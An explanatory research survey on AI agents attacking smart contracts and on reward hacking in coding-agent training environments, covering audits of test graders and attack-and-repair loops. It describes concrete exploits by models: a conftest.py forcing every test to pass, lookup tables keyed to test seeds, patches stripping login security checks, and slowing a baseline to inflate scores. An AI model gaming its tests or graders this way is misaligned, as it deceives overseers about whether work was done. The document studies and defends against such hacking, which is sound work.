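*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on copies of real blockchains. On 200 past thefts, GPT-5.5 recovered an average of 43.7% of the original attacker's profit, at $2.39 per case. The agents were told which function was vulnerable and what type of flaw it had. When GPT-5.5 had to find both itself, it scored 37.5%.

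The thefts were also public, so an agent may remember the answer or, with internet access, look it up. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Copying*, measured the effect by altering the contracts so that published attacks no longer worked. For example, a user might have to register before calling the vulnerable function. The researchers kept a change only if the old attack failed, an adapted one succeeded, and normal use still worked. They also checked that the adapted attack failed once they had repaired the original flaw. When they gave agents the public answers, success across finding, exploiting and patching flaws was 10.9 percentage points lower on the altered contracts than on the originals.

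Copying inflates the benchmark scores, but a thief has no reason to avoid it, because developers often reuse other protocols' code along with its flaws, as Beets and BEX did with Balancer's.

In the newest results, from November 2026, Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* compares AI agents directly with human auditors. The agents audited code from eight old audits by the firm Dedaub, whose auditors had found 61 serious bugs, without seeing the reports. On the six audits of code in Solidity, Ethereum's main contract language, the median agent found 23% of the serious bugs in June and 45% about four months later. By then, a single short prompt to Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra did better than the elaborate multi-step systems Dedaub had tested in June.

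Across all eight audits, the agents together found 32 of the 61 bugs, including 17 of the 22 rated critical or high. They also found 16 serious bugs that the auditors had missed, none of them critical. This overlap gives an estimate of how many bugs neither side found. The auditors had found 32 of the agents' 48 serious bugs, or two thirds. If they caught the same share of all the bugs, the total is 61 / (2/3), or about 92. The two sides together found 77, which leaves about 15. The true number is probably higher, because this method assumes that the two searches are independent, whereas people and models both tend to find the obvious bugs first.

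The sample is small, Dedaub ran each agent only once, and the company sells human audits. Its auditors did not use AI in the original work, so the comparison does not measure what they can do with AI now.

### What cheap attack changes for audits

At Xiao and colleagues' prices, a search costs $1,738 for each vulnerable contract found, so it becomes worth attacking old contracts and those holding only a few thousand dollars. DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* quotes Gabi Urrutia of the security firm Halborn as saying that "'Audited once' is no longer a serious security model." Urrutia's example is the protocol Truebit, which lost $26 million through code more than five years old. Nobody has confirmed that the attacker used AI, and security firms benefit when clients buy repeated checks. But Dedaub's results support auditing code more than once. Its two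 tests used the same code from six Solidity audits, and the typical agent found about twice as many of the bugs in the second test.

An audit can therefore become outdated even without a code change like the one at Euler, so a protocol that passed a scan in June may fail one in October.

Defenders can run the same searches, but Gervais and Zhou argue that the economics favor attackers. They calculate that if one contract in a thousand is vulnerable, an attacker breaks even on exploits worth $6,000, while a defender breaks even at $60,000. A reward of 10% of the money at risk would produce this tenfold gap. But the gap applies to outsiders who search many protocols for rewards. A protocol's own developers need to scan only their own code, and they avoid the whole loss if they find the flaw first.

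Developers can search their code for flaws with AI at low cost. Dedaub's most expensive system used about $756 of computing per 10,000 lines of code, and a single prompt to a leading model cost $13 to $22. In Huang and colleagues' collection of 541 thefts, the median attacker made $49,000. For a 10,000-line protocol facing a loss of that size, the $756 search pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a theft by about 1.5 percentage points. The harder part for developers is finding every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one.

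Searching before release makes sense because nobody else can exploit what turns up. Gervais and Zhou estimated how often A1 would produce a working exploit before the real attack. With o3-pro, the chance was 47% if A1 started as soon as the flaw appeared and 21% if it started a week later. Their abstract gives a steeper fall, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but the first range ignores A1's failures and the second includes them. Emergency pauses are slow. Of the 87 victims in *SoK* that had a pause function, 51 used it within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour.

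Many contracts can't be repaired after release. In Huang and colleagues' collection, 388 of the 541 thefts involved contracts without the usual mechanism for upgrades. Where repair was possible, AI agents often did it badly. GPT-5.5's patches stopped the attack in 47.9% of cases, but only 23.4% both stopped it and allowed earlier legitimate transactions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 98.9% and 1.1%. A test that only replayed the attack would have accepted nearly all of Gemini's patches, although almost every one broke normal use. Anyone who uses AI to repair a grader also needs to check that honest solutions still pass.

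When an audit of a training environment finds no exploit, the report should state which model searched for one, how many attempts it had, and what they cost, because stronger attackers find more hackable tasks. A developer who later uses the environment to train a more capable model should repeat the search with an attacker at least as strong as that model, even if the grader hasn't changed.

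## Auditing the tests that train coding agents

A simulated theft from a DeFi protocol is easy to confirm, because the attacker ends with more money than before. Passing a coding task's tests is weaker evidence of an exploit, because the agent's patch (its set of changes to the code) may be a trick, an honest mistake that the tests miss, or a correct fix. An auditor who asks a model to cheat and counts every pass as an exploit will therefore count some correct fixes as exploits.

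Tests also reject correct code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on graders, defines the false acceptance rate as the share of wrong solutions that a grader rewards, and the false rejection rate as the share of correct solutions that it does not reward.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines false acceptance in detail. The first version, from June, relied on a model's judgment at several steps. The November version runs code at those steps instead, and some of the original results no longer hold.

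### From a passing patch to a confirmed exploit

Rajan attacked tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug fixes and other changes to open-source Python projects. OpenAI published it in 2024 after engineers screened 1,699 candidate tasks. The sample was the first 50 tasks, minus one whose reference solution failed in Rajan's setup. The same audit works for training sets, because they also commonly use a project's own tests as the grader.

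The procedure has four steps:

1. An attacking model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the issue, the tests that a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the reference solution. It proposes up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue.
2. The benchmark's own software runs each patch that the attacker rated at least 7 out of 10 for confidence.
3. A program compares the text of each passing patch with the reference solution, ignoring spaces and comments. If they match, the patch is a correct fix and not an exploit.
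4. For the remaining patches, Claude Opus 5.5 writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The script runs twice on the reference solution, to weed out inputs with unstable results, and once on the patch. If any result differs, Rajan counts the patch as an exploit and the task as hackable.

One task shows what the comparison can catch. Django, a toolkit for building websites, could not properly send data held in a `memoryview`, a Python object that gives access to raw bytes. The reference solution returns `bytes(value)`. Three of the attacker's patches passed the tests:

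| What the patch returns | Compared with the reference solution |
|---|---|
| The literal text `b'memoryview'`, whatever the input | Different |
| The bytes, decoded as text and encoded again | Different: crashes on bytes that are not valid text |
| `value.tobytes()` | Same on every input tried |

With the first patch, a site that tried to send an image this way would send the word "memoryview" instead. The second patch could easily be an honest mistake, but that makes no difference to an audit of the grader. When the U.S. standards agency NIST assesses cheating in evaluations, it likewise considers the evaluator's intent, not what the model understood. The third patch is a correct fix, although the attacker had offered it as a way to cheat.

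Of the 127 patches that Rajan ran, 25 passed, across 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, the only passing patches were the reference solution or trivial rewordings of it. That left 11 hackable tasks out of 49, or 22.4%. Without the comparison to the reference solutions, all 14 tasks would have counted as hackable, or 28.6%.

### What a hackability rate measures

Rajan then repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the excerpt from the reference solution and three times without it. The tests were the same throughout.

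| Attacker | Hackable tasks, of 49 | Tasks where the difference shows on a case the issue states |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 4, shown the excerpt | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown the excerpt | 28, 29, 28 (57.8%) | 12, 11, 9 (21.8%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown it | 14, 18, 15 (32.0%) | 5, 7, 3 (10.2%) |

A hackability rate therefore depends on both the tests and the attacker. It also depends on how many times the attacker tries, since the three runs in the second row together found exploits on 35 different tasks.

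The comparison matters most when the attacker can't see the reference solution. In that case, 28 of the 91 passing patches (31%) were the reference solution, compared with 6 of 141 when the attacker had the excerpt and knew what to avoid. The attacker labeled one of its supposed exploits "minimal true fix". When a bug is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the real fix. The model may also have remembered some answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for a Django task in Rajan's sample when given the task's name and a fragment of its description.

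A patch that behaves differently from the reference solution is not always wrong. In one Django task, the issue concerned an empty list of fields. The attacker's patch handled only an empty list, while the reference solution handled any empty collection. Few maintainers would call that patch a cheat. When Rajan read the first attacker's patches and counted only those that looked like real hacks, the rate fell from 22.4% to 16.3%. Counting only differences on cases stated in the issue gives 8.2%. A model wrote the labels used for that last count, and they can be wrong too. The `memoryview` patch that crashes on some bytes was not labeled as differing on a stated case, although Rajan's notes describe that kind of data as the case in the issue.

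The sample is also small, and it isn't random, because all 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects. Even for a random sample, 11 hackable tasks out of 49 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 36%. The close agreement between runs of Sonnet 5.5 shows that the attacker is consistent on these tasks, but it isn't evidence about the other 451. The attacker also isn't a close stand-in for a model in training, because it sees the tests, which the model usually does not, and gets far fewer attempts.

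Rajan checked the audit against the results of 134 public submissions to the benchmark. If weak tests let wrong patches through, models should pass hackable tasks more often. The tasks flagged as hackable in one run of Sonnet 5.5 had a pass rate 28.6 percentage points higher than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap reflects which tasks are passable at all, since flagging every task on which the attacker got any patch to pass, correct or not, gave nearly the same gap, 27.1 points. With all three runs pooled, weak tests still seemed to have a modest effect. The first version of the study had relied on a correlation of this kind, which is a poor way to validate an audit.

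### Wrong fixes in training data

The more direct question is whether models have learned from wrong patches. SWE-smith is a collection of training tasks made by putting bugs into working software, so each reference solution undoes the bug. The SWE-smith release includes 5,016 trajectories (records of an agent's attempts) that were used to train the model SWE-agent-LM-32B. Each was kept because its patch passed the tests. The tests chose examples for the model to imitate rather than scoring it during reinforcement learning, but accepting a wrong patch has a similar effect because the model learns from it.

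Rajan recovered 3,973 patches, of which 280 matched the reference solution. From the others, Rajan ran one per task in 12 projects and got a clear result for 873:

| Result | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Behaves differently on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaves differently on a case the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged by a model to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

In the last step, Claude Opus 5.5 read the issue, both patches and the results for each of the 169 cases. It judged 60 to be wrong fixes, 91 to be harmless differences, such as a change in the order or format of the output, and 18 to be unclear. A second model, which could not see these verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and identified 32 others. The rate of wrong fixes is 6.4% if we count only those both models identified, and 10.5% if we count those either model identified.

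Programmers often make a random process repeatable in tests by fixing its starting value, called a seed. One of the agent's wrong fixes examined the random-number generator to recognize the tests' seeds, then returned answers from a table the agent had written. This is the same method as the factorial lookup table, but someone skimming the code could miss it. Another patch removed two security checks from a login service, including the one that requires an encrypted connection.

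No person labeled any of these cases, and the models that wrote the scripts and reviewed the results all came from one developer. The 12 projects were not randomly selected. The 873 patches also exclude exact copies of the reference solution, and adding those back in proportion would lower the 6.9% figure to about 6.4%. However, the reviewing models did not check the 361 patches that differed only on cases the issue does not mention, and some of those may have broken something else.

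The reference solution can also be wrong. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

Rajan found lower rates in two other collections. In R2E-Gym's training data, a model judged 26 of 485 patches wrong (5.4%). In a sample from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, stricter model reviews confirmed that 9 of 384 were wrong (2.3%). Two of those nine came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work that the project's developers had bundled into the same update, so a patch could ignore the issue and still earn full reward.

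### Flaws in the grading system

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks at whether an agent can interfere with the system that runs the tests, rather than at what the tests check. Its tool, BenchJack, has a coding agent map how a benchmark produces its scores, search for known types of weakness and build a working exploit.

The exploit on SWE-bench Verified was a nine-line file named `conftest.py`, which the testing program loads automatically. Before grading, the benchmark restored the original test files but left new files in place, so the agent's `conftest.py` still ran and changed every test result to a pass. Better tests would not have helped, because the file would have overwritten their results too. The remedy is to keep the agent's files away from whatever records the score.

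BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving a task, and it reported 219 flaws. The number of flaws is a poor measure of the danger because most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task is enough to compromise the whole benchmark. Similarly, one missing check at Euler exposed every pool. BenchJack's near-100% rates don't conflict with Rajan's 22.4%, because Rajan checked task by task whether the tests themselves would accept a wrong patch, whereas BenchJack needed only one way to bypass the tests.

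### Audits of real attempts

An attacker shows what a grader would accept if someone tried to cheat. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, examined what it had already accepted. They took 4,487 passing attempts by leading models on five benchmarks and had an agent search each one for an unmet requirement. To refute an attempt, the agent needed a new test that

- checks something the task's instruction requires,
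- passes on the reference solution, and
- fails on the attempt.

A second agent then reviewed the test against the instruction alone. The first condition is needed because a reference solution contains many choices that the instruction doesn't require, such as the wording of an error message. A test based only on the reference would fail agents that chose differently. The second condition guards against incorrect tests.

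In one refuted attempt, the agent had to add a way to assign values to a list in reverse order to a small programming language. Its code copied the values one at a time, directly into the list. If `a` contains 1, 2 and 3, the instruction `a[::-1] = a` should produce 3, 2, 1. The agent's code first writes 1 into the last position, overwriting the 3 before copying it, and ends with 1, 2, 1. The official tests always took the new values from a separate list, where this problem can't occur.

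Yao and colleagues refuted 34.4% of the passing attempts. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of longer tasks with handwritten tests. Nearly two thirds of the attempts came from DeepSWE, so the overall figure mostly reflects that benchmark.

Rajan also audited DeepSWE and confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that had passed, or 0.9%. The two studies used different models' attempts and different versions of the test, but Rajan's intermediate numbers suggest that much of the nearly fiftyfold gap comes from the later stages of Rajan's review. Of the 1,344 patches, 542 (40%, close to TestJack's rate) behaved differently from the reference solution on something the instruction states. Two models both classified 47 of those as wrong. A stricter review by a model then confirmed 12 of the 47, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided.

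So the two audits may well have found similar numbers of differences but used different standards for which ones matter. Neither had people label the results, and neither rate should be taken as the true share of wrong passes on DeepSWE. An audit report is much more useful if it gives the count at each stage, as Rajan's does, because readers can then see how much of the headline figure depends on judgment.

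### Repairs that only looked right

The usual way to repair a hackable task is to add a test that fails on the exploit. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests and a judging model decide whether each one blocked its exploit. Running a new test on both the reference solution and the exploit answers the same question:

| On the reference solution | On the exploit | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The test blocks the exploit |
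| Passes | Passes | The test does not affect the exploit |
| Fails | Passes or fails | The test rejects a correct solution |

The third case was the most common. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) failed. The causes were ordinary programming mistakes. One test asserted that `escape()` decodes special characters, when it is meant to encode them. Adding that test to the grader would have blocked every correct solution along with the exploit, much as most of Gemini's patches for DeFi contracts blocked normal use along with the attack.

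Rajan's remedy is to run every new test on the reference solution first and discard any that fail. This needs no judgment and little computing. But it can't catch tests that pass on both programs, which the judging model also often missed.

Across four versions of the repair process, the judge issued 92 verdicts that a test blocked an exploit. Of the 61 that could be checked by execution, 30 were wrong. With the gate in place, the judge did better but was still wrong on 16 of 42, and in all 16 the exploit passed the new test. In the run without the gate, the judge's verdicts implied that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

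Bugs in Rajan's own code caused part of the problem. Some of the repair runs looked up exploits by their position in a file that a later experiment had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 exploits they targeted were not the ones Rajan had verified. Another script applied only the parts of a patch that fitted, then ran the tests anyway. Neither mistake produced an error message. The first version of the study had reported that nine of eleven tasks were repaired. An auditor's software needs to stop when a patch does not apply in full, and to store each exploit with the exact version of the task it defeats.

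The later process does better. Rajan eventually confirmed 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's data, and for 290 of them produced a test that the reference solution passes and the wrong fix fails. Other researchers have gone further and tried repeating attack and repair in a loop, on a larger scale.

### When correct code fails

Passing the gate shows that a test accepts one correct solution, but there may be many others. The review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes how Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified in *SWE-ABS*. They inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where their new tests depended on particular behavior of the reference solution. They revised or removed those tests before reporting that the stronger tests rejected 19.78% of patches that had passed the original tests. Without the inspection, they would have counted some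 valid solutions as wrong.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for something the task description did not mention.

One task is to make a diagram tool show the types that programmers attach to their variables. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which doesn't appear in the description, so an agent that solves the problem with a function by another name fails before any test runs. Another task comes from an update that fixed three bugs. The tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

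OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of all 500. Wang and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that flawed tests pass incorrect solutions, but OpenAI found that they reject correct ones. The mistake is easy to make because "flawed test" can refer to either error.

It is harder to prove that a test rejects correct patches than that it accepts wrong ones. A wrong patch that passes is enough to expose a weak test, but a patch that fails may simply be wrong. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem when they audited SWE-Gym, a training set. Two models read every check in a task's tests and flagged those that might reject a correct fix. For each flagged check, an agent wrote an alternative solution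 that followed the issue but differed from the reference solution on the detail being checked, then ran the tests on it.

In 55% of 2,001 tasks, the tests rejected an alternative that at least one of the models rated as reasonable. For example, one issue requests a warning that a feature will be removed but doesn't specify the wording, and the test accepts only the original developers' exact sentence. Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative, but whether the alternative is reasonable is a judgment. Two of the researchers checked a sample without seeing the models' verdicts, and both agreed that the issue left the detail open for 33 of 45 flagged checks, so the true rate may be somewhat below 55%, though still high.

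These errors are most common in tasks that look hard. In a sample of the original tasks, tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues' starting model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A developer who sees a score of zero should check the tests before concluding that the model lacks the skill.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) shows that model judges can do this first screening well. Aggarwal and Hu had two models read a task's description and tests, and counted the task as too strict only if both agreed. On 206 tasks with known answers, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, compared with 18% for one of the models alone. The pair did far better than Rajan's judge, probably because its question was easier for a model. It compared two texts, in mostly clear-cut cases, while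 Rajan's judge had to predict how a program would behave. Running the program can show that directly, so there is little reason to have a model predict it.

A developer can repair an overly strict task by loosening the test or by adding the missing requirement to the instruction. When Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests of flagged tasks, 61% of 2,186 previously failing patches passed. But 29% also passed when they forced the model to loosen tests that both judges considered sound, so some of the 61% were probably wrong patches. One loosened test accepted any absolute file path containing a program's name, even if the path was wrong.

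Zhang and colleagues mostly changed the instruction instead, which leaves the tests as strict as before. On one task, adding one sentence raised the starting model's score from zero to seven passes in eight attempts. However, only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the researchers' checks, and an added requirement can give away the solution. Zeng and colleagues' repair method never changes the instruction. That restriction makes sense for blocking exploits, but it rules out the simplest fix for an unstated requirement.

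### Why an audit must count both errors

An audit that measures only how often a grader accepts wrong solutions, or only how often it rejects correct ones, favors changes that make the other error worse. A grader can eliminate either error by rejecting or accepting everything. Suppose a grader accepts 25% of wrong solutions and rejects 5% of correct ones. Correct solutions then pass 95% of the time and wrong ones 25%, a gap of 70 percentage points. Stricter tests cut false acceptance to 5% but raise false rejection to 35%. An audit that looked only for exploits would report an 80% drop in false acceptance. But correct solutions now pass only 65% of the time, so the gap has shrunk to 60 points and the reward separates right from wrong less well.

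*Checking the Checkers* gives this gap as

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

for errors that depend only on whether a solution is correct. Real errors are less even, since a trick that works once will usually work again, so J can't replace a search for exploits. It does show why a lower exploit count alone is not evidence of a better grader.

Few audits report the two rates needed for this formula, and their percentages are easy to confuse. Rajan's 22.4% is the share of tasks that accept at least one exploit. TestJack's 34.4% is the share of passing attempts that are wrong. Neither is the share of wrong solutions that pass, which would require counting the wrong solutions that failed. Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of error on one training set, but in different units. They found that 55% of tasks rejected a correct fix, and that 26.1% of the distinct passing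 patches they examined broke something that had worked before. The 26.1% leaves out incomplete fixes, so it is probably low. However, when two of the researchers each checked by hand 15 of the patches said to have broken something, one confirmed only 10 as wrong and the other only 12.

According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), the original screening for SWE-bench Verified flagged 61.1% of the candidates for unfair tests but measured only whether tests wrongly reject a valid patch. It therefore did not measure the weakness that Rajan later exploited, and OpenAI's audit found that many overly strict tests had remained as well.

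*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a larger repair effort, had a similar weakness. It set the right standard for a task: every solution that satisfies the instruction should pass, and every other solution should fail. Its 23 engineers spent 404 hours on a benchmark of 731 tasks, and the project repaired or removed 480. To check a rewritten instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the text alone. The team kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is an excellent check for tests that reject correct solutions, but it can't reveal whether wrong solutions also pass. The team relied mainly on reviewers to notice weak tests. Because the engineers did not write new tests, the team discarded 33 tasks with weak tests and repaired one.

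Rajan then attacked 100 of the 642 remaining tasks and found exploits on 23. In one, the agent was supposed to write code that rewrites database queries but instead supplied a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another 35 tasks had a passing patch that Rajan could not classify. The attacker had just two tries at each task, one with the tests visible and one without.

Reviewers who only read tests may miss weak ones, and models may miss more than people do. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the earlier version of the same benchmark. Engineers and AI agents examined the same suspicious tasks. The engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent-based review did so in 4.1%.

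To measure both errors, an auditor needs solutions already known to be correct or wrong. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) provides a pool of each for 619 tasks. It gives a test suite full credit only if the suite exposes the original bug, accepts every correct patch and rejects every wrong one. Rajan reports that only 9.21% of model-written test suites accepted the correct patches and rejected the wrong ones. A developer can build a smaller version for any training environment by saving each confirmed exploit and several different correct solutions, then rerunning them all whenever the grader changes.

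## Repairing Terminal-Bench graders with an automated attacker

Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands, such as configuring a server or recovering lost files. When the agent stops, a grader inspects the files and programs it left behind. Many training environments have the same design. Zeng and colleagues used Terminal-Bench to test whether AI models can find and repair weak graders without human help.

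They began with their audit of five task collections, which found exploits in 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (53%). The attacking models, which could not see the grader's code, earned full reward in 4,848 attempts, and a judging model classified 3,632 of those as exploits.

The exploits look real, since the researchers checked 49 of the tasks by hand and found no errors by the judge. The task counts are less certain. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the study, reported the same 3,632 exploits but only 323 hackable tasks out of 1,968, and 13 of 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The later increase in hackable tasks is entirely in Terminal-Bench and related collections, which overlap, so the researchers may have changed how they handled duplicates.

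Many tasks had several exploits. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents faked the installed software, the running program or the tool that reports the resolutions. A repair that blocked only one of these exploits would have left the other two open.

### Moving the grader out of reach

In the original tasks, the agent and the grader share a workspace, so the agent can tamper with software that the grader later uses. The exploit that changed every SWE-bench Verified result to a pass depended on similar access.

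Zeng and colleagues therefore moved the grader to a separate workspace. Their software runs the reference solution in a throwaway copy of the task and uses the changed files to list which files an agent is supposed to produce. After a real attempt, the software transfers only the listed files to a clean workspace, where the grader examines them. The first list is deliberately generous, often including the agent's whole working directory, so that honest solutions still work. A model then confirms that the task is still solvable, using the reference solution as a guide.

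Dan and colleagues also regrade every SWE-Bench Pro V2 patch in a clean workspace. Some agents that could not download a software component had forged one outside their patch, so their attempts passed in their own workspace but failed in the clean one. A clean workspace can't expose a forgery inside the patch, so the team inspects patches for those separately.

Simple measures like these can greatly reduce exploits by agents that nobody has told to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with shortcuts available, such as answers stored near the input files. Restricting file access, protecting the grader and verifying intermediate steps cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

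### The attack-and-repair loop

After the separation, Zeng and colleagues ran a loop on each task, using GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model than the ones that later tested the result:

1. The attacker reads the grader's code and the list of transferred files, then makes up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. A judging model sets aside any honest solutions.
2. The fixer studies a successful exploit and proposes a change to the workspace, the grader or the list of files. It may not change the instruction.
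3. The proposed repair goes through three checks. If it fails one, the fixer learns why and tries again.
4. Once a repair passes, the attacker starts on the new version. The loop ends after 15 rounds, or earlier if the attacker finds nothing more.

In the first check, a reviewing model compares the versions before and after the patch and rejects the patch if it hides the tests or weakens them without an adequate replacement. Without this check, a fixer could pass the other two with a grader that accepts almost anything.

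The second check replays stored solutions known to be correct, all of which must still pass. This blocks any repair that rejects one of them, as the faulty tests Rajan found rejected the reference solution.

In the third check, a model writes a new solution from the task instruction alone. This can catch a repair that accepts all the stored solutions but rejects a correct one written differently. On a task to build an image classifier, one proposed repair passed all 11 replays, but the new solution failed because it relied on an extra file that was no longer on the transfer list. The fixer put the file back on the list and kept its new defenses, and the next version passed.

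In the first version of the study, Zhong and colleagues tested repairs on KernelBench, where agents write faster programs for graphics chips, only against the reference solution, with no fresh solve. The reference solution never used the standard method shown in the task's instructions, so the fixers blocked that method along with the exploits, and no test revealed the mistake. The final grader stopped every test attack but also rejected every honest solution. After the researchers had a model loosen two of the defenses, the grader accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts and 92% of Claude Opus 4.7's, and still stopped every attack.

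In the October version, removing all three checks cut Claude Opus 5's honest success on Terminal-Bench from 91.2% to 71.2%. Removing only the replay cut it to 87.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. Removing either of the other two alone did not lower it, so the checks probably overlap to some extent.

### Results on 102 tasks

Stronger models then attacked the repaired tasks and also tried to solve them honestly. Claude Opus 5 made three attempts at each of 102 tasks under each condition. The table gives its success rate per attempt:

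| Version of the task | Honest solving | Attack without hints | Attack with known exploits as hints | Attack with the grader's code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate grader only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation alone defeated most of the known exploits, which mainly tampered with tools the grader used. It did little against an attacker that could read the grader's code, because that attacker could look for mistakes in what the grader checked.

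Honest solving fell by about six attempts out of 306, which could be chance. The drop was larger on SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, where Opus 5's honest success fell from 95.3% to 90.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 92.5% to 84.5%. Attacks also worked more often on the repaired SETA tasks, where Opus 5 succeeded in 35.1% of attempts without hints and 74.2% with the code.

The 102 Terminal-Bench tasks were all ones that Luna could both solve and exploit, so the starting rate of 69.9% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The comparison between versions is still fair.

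The attack success rate was 12.1%, and all of the roughly 37 successful attacks were on 18 tasks, where Opus 5 succeeded about two times in three. A developer should remove those tasks or repair them again before training on them.

Three failed attacks on each of the other 84 tasks are weak evidence that those tasks are safe. If an exploit works in 5% of attempts, an attacker will miss it in three attempts 86% of the time. At the same rate, a model that attempts the task 64 times during training will find it at least once 96% of the time. The model in training isn't told to cheat, so its chance per attempt may well be lower at first, but it gets many more attempts.

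### One repair or many?

It would be cheaper to collect many exploits first and fix them all together. Zeng and colleagues tried this, starting from the separated tasks. They collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task, in at most 45 tries, and then made a single repair. The rates are again for Opus 5, per attempt:

| Method | Honest solving | Attack without hints | Attack with the grader's code |
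|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single repair, no checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Single repair, with checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Up to 15 rounds, with checks | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The paper's main text compares the loop's 63.1% with the 72.5% for a single repair without checks. Comparing it with 83.3% is fairer, since both methods then have to preserve honest solutions. But the loop cost six times as much per task, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computing.

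There is good reason to expect repeated rounds of attack and repair to help, though. An attacker keeps using the easiest exploit until someone blocks it, so 15 attacks on one version may reveal much less than one attack on each of 15 successive versions. Each repair also adds code that may have new flaws, as Euler's later change did.

In a task to fix a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, the agent's files could at first replace the grader's tests, so the fixer narrowed the list of files to transfer and added protected tests. The attacker then disabled the function that compared answers. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, and the attacker overwrote it. The attacker later made up answers for the test cases or stopped the tests early, and each attack led to another repair. Opus 5, given the grader's code, beat the single-repair version in all three attempts and the final version in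 none.

Most of the improvement against attackers without the code came early. Opus 5's success rate was 13.1% after five rounds and 12.1% after fifteen. When Opus 5 had the code, its success rate fell from 72.9% to 63.1% over the same ten rounds and was still falling at the end.

People have run similar loops for years. In Codeforces programming contests, participants can submit inputs that break other people's accepted solutions. The site adds each successful input to its final tests, according to the LessWrong post *every benchmark is broken*. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) describe attacking their own graders while developing *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark of long programming projects. They tested each new check against both the attack that prompted it and the reference solutions.

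### How far can a grader rely on secrecy?

After the repairs, Opus 5 was about five times as likely to succeed if it could read the grader. The gap was wider on KernelBench, where Opus 5 never succeeded without access to the grader's code and succeeded in 81.1% of attempts with it. The rates were 0% and 62.9% for GPT-5.6-Sol, and 1.9% and 44.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first version of the study had also reported a 0% success rate on KernelBench, but none of its test attackers could read the grader.

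The lower figure would overstate the safety of a DeFi protocol, because its code is public. In training, the agent normally sees only the instruction and its workspace, so the rate without hints better reflects those conditions, at least at the start.

But an agent can infer how a grader works. In one KernelBench task, the score was a standard program's running time divided by that of the agent's program, so slowing down the standard program raised the score. Attackers that had read the grader's code used this trick twice, while none did in 49 attempts without the code. Zhong and colleagues note that an attacker could have worked it out from the scoring formula alone. Also, 49 attempts are too few to show that hiding the code would have protected the task in training. If the trick occurs in only 1% of attempts, a group of 64 will contain it nearly half the time, and training will then reinforce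 it.

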